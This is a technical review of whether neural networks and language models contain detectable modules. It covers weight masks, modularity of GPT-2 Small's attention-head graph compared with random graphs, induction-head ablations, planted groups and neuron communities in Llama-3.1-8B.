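Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering neurons because two computations can share a neuron and still use different weights. The neuron may do little more than carry signals between those weights. They instead choose a task and look for the weights that perform it. They freeze a trained network and train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. The remaining weights are enough to perform the chosen task.

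One of their experiments trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, which a single adding module could have handled. In a feedforward network, deleting the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, but left the second pair at 94%. The network had learned addition twice, in mostly separate sets of weights. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two tasks shared many weights, especially in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

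In image classifiers, researchers trained one weight mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and others with one class left out, keeping the output layer intact. Removing the weights that only one class needed reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes fell much less. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

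The groups from clustering, by contrast, showed almost no specialisation by class. The networks and methods differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that clustering a network's neurons can miss weights that are specific to one job. However, if a network can do the same job in several ways, a mask may keep only one of them. Training a mask also requires naming the job first, so the method can't produce a list of a network's modules.

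### Strong groups without separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built the groups into the network instead of searching for them. They joined two fully connected subnetworks of 100 neurons each with a chosen fraction of the possible connections between them. Each subnetwork received one digit. The network had to return the first digit or the second, depending on whether the two had the same parity, so the subnetworks needed to exchange only one bit.

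They measured specialisation by retraining a small output layer to read each digit from a subnetwork, by training weight masks, and by correlating activity across images that shared a digit. All three measures rose as the connections between the subnetworks became sparser. But networks with a modularity of 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5, could show little or no specialisation. Two of the measures began to rise only when modularity exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the subnetworks remained.

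These groups are far above the detectability threshold. For two equal groups, λ is twice the modularity, so a modularity of 0.35 means λ = 0.7. Each neuron sends about 118 connections, so dλ² is about 58 by this report's calculation. An algorithm should recover the two subnetworks easily from their connections, but they may still perform much the same function. The task is small and artificial, and larger networks may specialise more readily, but this network is a counterexample to the idea that recoverable groups must have separate functions.

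Later work has also found the reverse, that ordinary training can fail to produce separate groups when a task has separate parts. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) used a task with four independent parts, and spectral clustering of the weights showed four clear groups only when training included a penalty modelled on the noise in biological neurons. Researchers have also trained networks directly for clusterable weights, but Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) note in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that the resulting groups do not reliably specialise more than those in ordinary networks.

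## The attention heads of GPT-2: an ordinary modularity and a strong ablation result

Two findings about the groups of attention heads in Wang's map of GPT-2 Small seem to conflict. The groups have a modularity of 0.283, which is about what a random graph of the same size and density should have. Yet freezing one of the groups almost eliminates the model's ability to copy text from earlier in its input, while freezing randomly chosen heads barely affects it.

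### Links between heads

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from that token and earlier ones. The match determines which tokens the head attends to, and the head moves values from those tokens to the current one. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Wang computes a separate coupling coefficient C for each of these three channels. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and therefore 28,512 candidate channels.

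C² averages the squared cosines between the earlier head's output directions and the later head's input directions, weighted by how strongly each head uses each direction. If the later head is equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions and the earlier head's output lies entirely along one of them, the squared cosines are 1 and 0, so C² is 0.5. A random rotation spreads the earlier head's output evenly, on average, over the stream's 768 dimensions, so the chance level is 1/768.

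Wang also derives the exact variance of C² under such rotations, which gives every channel a z-score. In the key channel, 55% of pairs are at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% are at least two below. In an untrained model of the same shape, about 2% of pairs fall in each of these tails. Training clearly shapes these couplings, but heads can have unusual couplings without forming groups.

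Averaged over the three kinds of channel, 47% of pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance, so a graph of all such pairs would contain nearly half of the possible links. Wang instead looks for couplings that are exceptional even in a trained model, comparing each channel's score with those of other channels of the same kind that cross the same number of layers. Wang describes the typical channel by the median and a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect, then selects the 1,051 channels far enough above it that at most about 5% should be false discoveries. This *empirical null* relies on exceptional channels being rare.

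The choice of null strongly affects the graph. When Wang used the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strongest channels inflated the estimated spread, and 61% of the selected channels dropped out. Sparser graphs have higher modularity by chance. We estimate that a random graph with 61% fewer links would score about 0.47 instead of 0.28, so a modularity of 0.283 means little without a comparison to random graphs of the same density.

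### Five communities and a random graph

To build the head graph, Wang links two heads if at least one channel between them was selected, and weights the link by the number of selected channels. The graph has 717 links among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have none. The reported totals imply that 391 links have weight 1, 318 have weight 2 and 8 have weight 3. The Louvain algorithm divides the 133 heads into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283.

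Wang tests individual couplings against chance but does not compare this modularity with that of a random graph. The comparison below is this text's own estimate, based on Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula. There are 133 × 132/2 = 8,778 pairs of heads, so the probability of a link is

p = 717/8,778 ≈ 0.082

and pn is about 10.9. A random graph should therefore reach

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − 0.082)/10.9) ≈ 0.28

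This ignores the weights. Reichardt and Bornholdt derive their formula from a more general one, in which the score depends on how much the links vary. With s for the standard deviation of the weight over all pairs, counting unlinked pairs as 0, and W for the total weight, it becomes

Q ≈ 0.485 n^(3/2) s / W

The mean weight is 1,051/8,778, or 0.120. The mean squared weight is (391 × 1 + 318 × 4 + 8 × 9)/8,778, or 0.198. This gives

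s = √(0.198 − 0.120²) ≈ 0.43

and

Q ≈ 0.485 × 1,534 × 0.43/1,051 ≈ 0.30

The observed modularity of 0.283 falls within the estimated chance range of 0.28 to 0.30, so it is not evidence of more grouping than chance would produce.

The estimate is rough because the constant 0.97 is unproved. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) survey the proven bounds in *Modularity and random graphs*. At this density, those bounds only place the best modularity of a large random graph between about 0.20 and 0.93. McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing the score with that of a random partition of the same graph. A random partition scores below zero on average, so almost any partition that an algorithm finds would look impressive by comparison.

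The estimate also ignores three properties of the head graph:

- **Unequal degrees.** In a random graph of 144 nodes with 717 links, we would expect about 0.007 nodes without links, and the head graph has 11. Its degrees are therefore much more unequal than the formula assumes. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, this lowers the score expected by chance. If the degrees varied as much as an exponential distribution, the estimate of 0.30 would fall to about 0.27.
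- **Layers.** Heads in the same layer can't be linked, which rules out about 8% of all pairs. Links are also roughly twice as common between heads ten layers apart as between heads in neighbouring layers. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the expected score.
- **Small size.** The formula is for large graphs, and a graph of 133 nodes can differ noticeably from it. Louvain may also miss the best partition, in which case its score on a random graph would be somewhat lower than the formula predicts.

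These corrections could easily move the expected score by a few hundredths in either direction. The observed modularity could be slightly above chance, but it is very unlikely to be far above it.

Converting the modularity score to a Kesten–Stigum number leads to the same conclusion. For five equal groups, λ is 0.283 × 5/4, or 0.35, and dλ² is about 1.35. This exceeds the threshold of 1, but the best five-group partition of a graph with no groups also exceeds it. Real groups could still be present, since five planted groups in a large graph with this mean degree become detectable when their modularity reaches about 0.24.

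### What shuffled copies could settle

A better comparison would shuffle the head graph itself by repeatedly choosing two links of equal weight, whose earlier heads share a layer and whose later heads share a layer, and exchanging the later heads. This preserves the weights, each head's number of incoming and outgoing links, and the number of links between every two layers, but destroys any further preference of particular heads for one another. Links should keep their weights during the shuffle because the channels are strongly related. If the channels had been selected independently, only about 40 pairs of heads would have more than one channel, but 326 do.

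This follows the advice in *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper that adapts methods from network neuroscience to transformers. It recommends null models that preserve a graph's architecture, density, degrees and layer order. For graphs of attention heads, it recommends also preserving the density of links between each pair of layers.

Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, developed a related null model for networks whose links all run in one direction through a series of layers, such as citation networks. They caution that such a network can have high modularity simply because the usual null model ignores the layers. But in their tests, partitions found with ordinary modularity scored about as well under the layered null model as partitions chosen to score well under it. The layers may therefore have less effect on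 which communities Wang found than on how surprising their modularity is.

Running Louvain on the shuffled copies would show whether the modularity of 0.283 is higher than degrees and layers alone would produce. It would also help interpret the agreement between runs, which is better evidence for these communities than the modularity. Wang ran Louvain with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six, with modularities from 0.264 to 0.285. The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the first run and the other nine, it averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67.

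In a large random graph, the best partitions are nearly unrelated to each other, so agreement this close suggests that something in the graph favours these groups. But this graph has only 133 heads, and Louvain can understate how much good partitions differ. A few heads with many links could also make the runs agree even if there were no modules. If Louvain runs agreed much less on the shuffled copies, that would be good evidence that the partition is recoverable, even if its modularity were no higher than in those copies.

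The communities' spread across layers needs no special explanation. Wang calls them vertical because each spans at least eight of the twelve layers, but a random set of 19 heads, the size of the smallest community, would include heads from about ten layers.

### Freezing the induction community

One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as *induction heads* from their behaviour. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict the token that followed it. All five shared a community in each of the ten runs. If communities of these sizes were unrelated to what heads do, the chance of all five sharing one would be about 0.2%, by this text's calculation. The partition therefore seems to reflect something about function, probably because the induction heads share an input. Each one's strongest key coupling comes from the same layer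 4 head, which passes on information about the previous token.

To test the community, Wang used prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Wang measured how much the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, falls from the first block to the second. Normally it falls from 12.61 to 0.21, a gain of 12.40.

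Wang froze each head in the community by replacing the values it gathers with their average over many prompts. The head still adds to the residual stream, but it adds the same vector for every input. This disrupts the model less than setting the output to zero, because later layers are adapted to the average output and removing it could cause unrelated damage.

Freezing all 30 heads raised the loss on the second block to 11.76 and hardly changed the loss on the first block, which removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing five random sets, each with as many heads in each layer as the original set, removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. The difference is too large to attribute to the number of frozen heads or their depth.

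Wang also froze parts of the community:

| Frozen heads | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of matched controls | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head in layer 4 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

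Freezing only the previous-token head has little effect, as does freezing only the other 24 heads, but freezing all 25 destroys 72.9% of the gain. Some of the 24 can apparently take over when the previous-token head is frozen. Testing heads one at a time would miss this backup, so the community provides information that the list of known induction heads does not.

The result is weaker evidence of where the community's boundary lies. None of the controls combines the six known heads with 24 random ones. If ablating such a set also destroyed about 95% of the gain, the six known heads would explain the result, and the rest of the partition would add nothing. Ablating only the community's other 24 heads did less damage than ablating at least one of their five random control sets. Testing heads that move in or out of the community between Louvain runs would also help, since all the ablations on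 GPT-2 Small used the first run's partition.

### Other models

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models, each time freezing the community with the most induction heads. The controls in the table are medians over five random sets. One kind matches the community's number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only its total size and excludes its members. (The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 Small differs from the one above because the random sets were drawn again.)

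| Model | Heads frozen | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched controls | Size-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
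| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 Medium is the clearest replication, and in one respect more striking than the original. Freezing the five induction heads has almost no effect, but freezing a community of 47 heads, an eighth of the model's heads, destroys nearly all copying. Pythia-160M also supports the result, although its community contains only three of the five induction heads and freezing the layer-matched controls also does some damage.

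The ablation result does not carry over to GPT-Neo. Removing random sets of heads from that model destroys almost as much copying as removing the community does, so the experiment can't show that the community is special. Wang treats this as a caveat and suggests that GPT-Neo's residual stream is fragile, with 43% of the variance in a single dimension.

The Pythia-2.8B result is harder to interpret. The community has 443 heads and makes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so there aren't enough other heads for a separate layer-matched control. Wang made up the shortfall with 222 heads from the community itself, and freezing these mixed sets destroyed 90.5% of the gain. This might be because the sets included important members of the community, or because freezing that many heads in those layers breaks copying anyway. The size-matched controls support the first explanation, since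 freezing 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, but those heads come from a different mix of layers. Locating copying somewhere in 43% of a model's heads is also a weak claim about modules. If heads were assigned to this community at random, it would contain at least four of the five induction heads about 11% of the time.

In GPT-2 Large, the damage was partly general. Freezing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 Small. It also made the model predict the second block worse than the first, which is why the table shows more than 100% of the gain destroyed.

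### How both results can hold

Modularity adds up contributions from every link in the graph, while the ablation tests whether one ability depends on one set of heads. A few links can therefore matter a great deal for that ability but hardly affect modularity. The previous-token head has at most five links to the induction heads, with a combined weight of at most 15, or 1.4% of the total weight of 1,051. Modularity would be nearly the same if these were ordinary links.

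A set of heads can also contain everything needed for a task without being well separated from the rest of the network. If each community's share of the link weight matches its share of the heads, only about half of the total weight lies inside communities. The 30 heads may exchange a lot of information with the other 114 and still be the only ones needed for copying.

Another of Wang's experiments shows that ablation can have a large effect without targeting a group of heads or anything else that would be called a module. Wang took the ten directions in the residual stream that the model's heads share most strongly and chose the two with the strongest tie to a token's position compared with its identity. Deleting these two of the 768 dimensions throughout GPT-2 Small removed 92.3% of the copying gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. It also raised the loss on ordinary text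 by 1.6, so the damage was less specific than in the community experiment.

The ablation therefore supports the claim that copying in GPT-2 Small depends on heads in this community, including some that can replace one another. It doesn't show that the community does only copying, since two of the three heads known to supply the name in the indirect-object task also belong to it in every run. It also doesn't show that the other four communities have functions of their own, because Wang did not test them.

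The modularity score does not support the separate claim that the head graph as a whole is more divided into groups than a comparable random graph. The agreement between runs and the clustering of the induction heads suggest that some of the grouping is real. Someone who wanted to describe GPT-2 Small as a network of five modules would still need to compare the head graph with the shuffled graphs and ablate each of the other communities, testing several abilities.

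## Networks whose groups are known beforehand

In a few networks the groups are known, because a designer built them in or because training pushed the network towards them. These networks can be used to measure how often a method finds groups that are there. The true groups in GPT-2 Small's head graph are unknown, so nobody can tell how many of them Louvain missed.

### Heads that share keys and values

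Llama-3.1-8B uses *grouped-query attention*. Each layer has 32 heads with their own query matrices but only eight pairs of key and value matrices, so each set of four heads shares one pair. The model's 1,024 heads form 256 of these sets. Li and colleagues tested whether their weight and activity graphs reflect these sets, and they fixed their hypotheses before collecting any data from the model.

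For the weight graph, they listed the strengths of each head's links from the heads in an earlier layer, then compared these lists between heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional.

| Channel | Heads in the same set | Heads in different sets |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| Values | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Queries | 0.981 | 0.958 |

Li and colleagues point out that the results for keys and values follow from the design, because heads that share a matrix receive nearly the same input through it. Each head has its own query matrix, so the result for queries is less trivial. But the formula for the strength of a query link also includes the shared key matrix, which probably explains part of the similarity.

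The four heads of a set are in the same layer, so the weight graph has no links between them. Instead, they have similar links to other heads. A block model can represent groups like this, but they don't count as modules and don't raise the modularity score.

In the activity graph, the sets do have stronger internal links. Within a layer, the absolute correlation between two heads averages 0.360 if they share a set and 0.176 if they don't. This doesn't follow directly from the design, since two heads with the same keys and values can still attend to different tokens.

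Li and colleagues then ran Louvain on the activity graph without giving it the sets. For each set, they measured the largest share of its heads that fell in one community. This share averaged 79.5%, compared with 68.5% when they shuffled the heads within each layer. The difference is about 16 standard deviations, so the communities clearly reflect the sets to some extent.

But the recovery is modest. On average, 3.2 of a set's four heads share a community, compared with 2.7 by chance, about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Large communities also make high scores easy to get, because putting all 1,024 heads in one community would score 100%. If Louvain split each layer's heads evenly between two communities, a random set of four would score 67.5% on average, by this text's calculation. That is close to the chance level Li and colleagues found, so their communities are probably much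 larger than the sets.

Modularity is a poor tool for finding groups this small. Each head has three partners in its set and 28 other heads in its layer outside the set. With the average correlations above, only about 18% of its link strength within the layer goes to its partners, and the share is smaller when links to the other 31 layers are included. The correct partition into 256 sets therefore can't have a modularity much above 0.18, and larger communities can easily score higher.

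The positive control, grouped-query attention, shows that Louvain responds to groups of four heads but does not separate them. The heads in each group share matrices, which is an unusually direct tie. Groups that arise in training have no such tie, so Louvain may be even less sensitive to them.

### A known circuit and a missing null

Li and colleagues compared their communities with the seven roles in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, which is a second control of this kind. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 21 or 22 belong to the community that contains most of the heads with their role, compared with about 17 when the roles are shuffled.

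They also ran the same analysis on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights. Agreement between roles and communities was 0.05 in that copy, compared with about 0.4 in the trained model and 0.17 for shuffled roles. The shuffled roles are the fairer comparison because the measure tends to rise with the number of communities, even when they are unrelated to the roles, and the random network probably had fewer communities among these 26 heads.

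Even the comparison with shuffled roles may be too lenient. Heads with the same role often lie at similar depths, and activity is strongly correlated within layers. Communities that reflected only depth would therefore partly match the roles. Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test.

Li and colleagues also list their rewired activity graphs as a null model for modularity itself, but they report no result from it. They give only the modularity of GPT-2 Small's activity graph (0.176) and that of the copy with random weights (0.008).

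This 21-fold difference can't replace a test against the null model, because a graph whose correlations are nearly equal has a modularity near zero for every partition and is therefore easy to exceed. As a rough estimate of what that missing test would show, Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula for weighted graphs gives a modularity of about 0.12 for 144 heads with no groups, assuming that the correlations follow a bell curve around zero and that Louvain uses only the positive ones, as it did here. The observed 0.176 is higher, but strong correlations within layers could explain some of the difference.

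### Groups planted before training

A researcher can also plant groups in a network and then train it. Filan and colleagues did this by changing the initial weights of image classifiers. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by β, and multiplied every weight between neurons with the same tag by

1 + 9(1 − β)

This keeps the average absolute weight the same. In block model terms, the planted signal strength is λ = 1 − β. Filan and colleagues used β = 0.6 for fully connected networks, which multiplies weights within a tag by 4.6 and gives λ = 0.4. For convolutional networks, they used β = 0.8, or λ = 0.2.

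They then trained the networks as usual and saw no loss of accuracy. The table gives average normalised cuts for networks trained on handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of planted networks that had lower cuts than all their shuffled copies.

| Network | Ordinary start | Planted groups | Shuffled copies of planted networks | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 |
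| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 of 5 |

In the fully connected networks the effect is large. The pruned networks have an apparent λ of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary start. Pruning probably amplifies the planted groups because it deletes the smallest weights, and most of those lie between tags. If one pruned such a network right after planting the groups, at least three quarters of the remaining weights between hidden neurons would lie within tags, compared with 10% by chance. (This is this text's own calculation.)

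The planted groups had little effect in the small convolutional networks, and none of the VGG networks with planted groups passed the shuffle test. By the formulas for dense layers, the groups in both the small convolutional networks and the fully connected networks started out at least five times as strong as needed to produce outlier singular values. The groups in the small convolutional networks were therefore strong enough to detect at first, so either training erased them or the clustering failed to pick them up afterwards.

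Filan and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by comparing the final clusters with the tags, but they report only the cuts. The share of weight within tags would also give an unbiased estimate of the final λ. The tags were set before training, so this share avoids the selection effect that inflates the score of a fitted partition.

They also penalised high normalised cuts throughout training, on small networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer. They fixed the size of each neuron's incoming weights so that the network couldn't lower its cut merely by rescaling neurons. After pruning, seven of ten networks had lower cuts than all their shuffles, compared with four of ten without the penalty, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

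### Groups that training creates

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give each neuron a position in space and penalise each connection by its length times its absolute weight. During training they also swap neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections. In one experiment, an ordinary penalty on weights made the network sparse but not modular, while the full method produced two parallel modules.

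In another task they knew the right division in advance. The network had to compute two outputs from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The outputs share no inputs, and the trained network split into two modules that match the formulas. Accuracy fell only slightly here, though on a different formula the error rose about tenfold. A clean split like this is a useful positive control, but an easy one, because when almost no weight connects two groups, λ is close to 1 and nearly any method will find them.

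A network trained by the same method to add numbers modulo 59 had three visible modules. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues interpret the modules as voters that correct one another's errors, but a majority vote among three should usually still give the right answer after one voter is removed. The modules are wired separately, but the network depends on all three for the same task.

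In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) arbitrarily divided the neurons of a layer into four equal blocks and trained the network with a reward for the share of squared weight inside the blocks. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly even when every weight matrix split completely into blocks. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models in this way.

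They first looked for groups in an ordinary image classifier. With two clusters, about 60% of the squared weight fell inside the clusters, which they compare with 50% for random clusters. They conclude that the clusters are heavily entangled, but even the extra 10 points may not be evidence of groups, because the 50% figure applies only to clusters chosen without looking at the weights. By this report's calculation, clustering a layer of Gaussian noise would give about 61% if the layer has 64 neurons on each side, or 56% with 256.

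Training a network to have separate blocks did not make the blocks specialise more. On CIFAR-10, some blocks were both necessary and sufficient for a class such as trucks, but blocks of the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In the language models, a single block could rarely handle an input alone, whether or not the training had rewarded separation. An ablation that harms one class more than others is weak evidence for a module, because ablating arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network can have the same effect. Separating the blocks did have the advantage of making the circuits for individual classes smaller.

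Other methods also fix the groups before training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trains recurrent networks so that two preset groups of neurons share as little information as possible. On a task of separating two chaotic signals, an index of how differently the groups connect to the two outputs rose from 0.021 to 0.173, but it varied widely between runs. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its learning rule as the inverse of community detection. The rule adjusts the connections until a partition chosen in advance gives the shortest description of a random walk on the network. A clustering method that minimises the same description length should find that partition easily, so the network would be a fairer test of other clustering methods.

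Usually the number of groups is unknown too. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* estimates it from the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. Every network has a largest gap, whether or not it has groups, so the rule needs to be checked on networks where the correct number of groups is one.

### Transformers with few connections

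Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

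For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it with all other units frozen at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task.

The resulting graphs are closer to a sparse block model than those in the previous sections. Each connection is either present or absent, so the analysis needs no cut-off or weight transformation. Each unit also has few enough connections for the Kesten–Stigum threshold to rule out weak groups.

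Gao and colleagues counted all the connections of the main components in three circuits. In the table, d is the average count for each circuit, and the threshold is how many of a unit's edges must stay inside its group for dλ² to equal 1. The thresholds were calculated for this report, assuming groups of equal size in a large random graph.

| Circuit | Components | Edges | Edges per component | Share inside, 2 groups | Share inside, 12 groups |
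|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 | 66% | 37% |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 | 63% | 33% |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 | 57% | 22% |

With 12 groups, 8.3% of the edges would fall within groups by chance. In a dense layer with 4,096 neurons on each side, the groups produce outlier singular values once about 9.4% of the weight is within groups. In the sparse graph with ten edges per unit, fast methods can detect the groups only if at least 37% of the edges are within them. Passing the threshold would mean much more in the sparse graph, because most people would call a group a module if 37% of its edges stayed inside it.

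The match with the theory is still imperfect. Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, so other units may have more edges. All layers use the same residual channels, which can turn some channels into hubs. Training determines which weights stay non-zero, so the edges are not independent. Gao and colleagues also kept at least four non-zero weights for every neuron and attention channel. This minimum has little effect on the degrees if units have ten edges on average, because only about 1% of nodes in a random graph with that average would have fewer than four. It has a larger effect in a sparser network.

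We also shouldn't expect a clustering algorithm to find the circuits themselves. The string-closing circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges attached to its main components, so it is poorly separated from the rest of the network. It has 12 units, counting the points where components connect to the residual stream. A large random graph contains huge numbers of connected sets of that size, and the edges alone wouldn't distinguish this one from the others.

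Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits, so researchers could test whether clustering groups a circuit's units together more often than chance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have interpretable roles of their own, far more than in a dense model. This makes it more reasonable to treat each weight as a meaningful edge.

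Results from sparse models may not transfer to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. They also trained some sparse models together with a dense model, using linear maps between the two. By editing one unit in the sparse model, they could change the dense model's output. But the maps link individual features, not groups of units.

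### Measuring a threshold by planting groups

Filan and colleagues' tags suggest a way to measure a threshold for a trained network without assuming that its weights come from a block model:

1. Take the trained network and shuffle the weights within each layer to remove any existing groups.
2. Give the hidden neurons random tags and strengthen the weights within tags, as Filan and colleagues did, for a chosen λ.
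3. Run the clustering method without the tags, then measure how well its clusters match them.
4. Repeat this many times for each of a range of λ, starting at zero.

The empirical threshold is the smallest λ at which the clusters match the tags better than they do in nearly all runs at λ = 0. It applies to one method on one architecture, and it includes the effects of layers, unequal weights and finite size that the theory leaves out. For a dense layer of 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the outlier formula predicts a threshold near λ = 0.05 for absolute weights. Filan and colleagues used values of 0.2 and 0.4, both far above this.

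One can do the same with other graphs, such as the graph of attention heads that Wang built for GPT-2 Small. Rewiring its links to plant five groups would show how strong the groups must be for the Louvain algorithm to recover them from only 133 heads.

Planting the tags in the unshuffled network is also worthwhile. Its existing structure competes with the tags, so the threshold will probably be higher. A poor match is ambiguous, because the method may have found the network's own groups instead. Changing a trained network's weights also damages what it has learned, so this tests the clustering method and not the network's behaviour. Planting the groups before training avoids the damage, but one then has to use the tags to measure how much of the planted signal remains after training.

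No published study appears to have measured such a recovery curve for a trained network. Filan and colleagues planted groups at only one strength per architecture, and grouped-query attention also provides only one. Béna and Goodman varied the connections between two built-in subnetworks in small steps, both in their study and in its later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021). However, they measured when the subnetworks began to do different jobs, not when an algorithm could find them.

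An empirical threshold would make negative results more useful. If a method reliably finds groups planted in the unshuffled network at λ = 0.1 but finds none when nothing is planted, the network probably has no groups of that kind with λ much above 0.1. It could still have groups of a different kind, such as overlapping ones or ones that differ in the signs of their weights.

A positive result would be harder to interpret, because smooth variation or differences between layers can also produce clusters in a real network. The planted tags are also random, so neurons that share a tag have no common function when the researcher assigns it. A method is still working correctly when it finds these groups, so finding groups above the empirical threshold can't by itself show that they do different jobs.

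## Neuron groups found from activity in large language models

A network's weights show which neurons can influence one another, but not which ones the network uses together. Researchers can find these groups by running a model on many texts and grouping the neurons that matter for the same predictions. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, did this on a large scale in November 2026. One of the thousands of groups it found has six neurons and makes a language model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

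The neurons belong to the model's *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They are a reasonable choice of nodes because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from *sparse autoencoders* do. Many researchers avoid single neurons because a concept need not correspond to any one of them. They often train sparse autoencoders instead, which re-describe a model's activity as a larger set of features.

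### From ten million prompts to a graph

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. They added about 500,000 prompts on behaviours that they expected to depend on few neurons. For each prompt, they gave every neuron the score

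|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's output at the last token and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's output were zero. As a check, they ranked the neurons of one layer on four kinds of arithmetic prompt. The top 40 included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that earlier research had linked to arithmetic by another method.

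Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt, and counted how often each pair appeared together. They converted each count to a z-score that allows for how common the two neurons are, because neurons that often score highly also appear together often by chance. They linked each pair that shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8, and used the z-score as the strength of the link.

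The Leiden algorithm then divided this graph into groups at six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024. The version they used keeps a group together only if the average link strength between its members is at least the resolution, so higher resolutions give smaller groups. They pooled the groups from all six runs and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

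### Removing a group, or everything else

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. A group passes on a prompt if three conditions hold within the same set of its layers:

- Removing the group changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
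- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the group and the always-on neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

The second condition excludes layers that don't matter for the prompt, where any group would appear sufficient.

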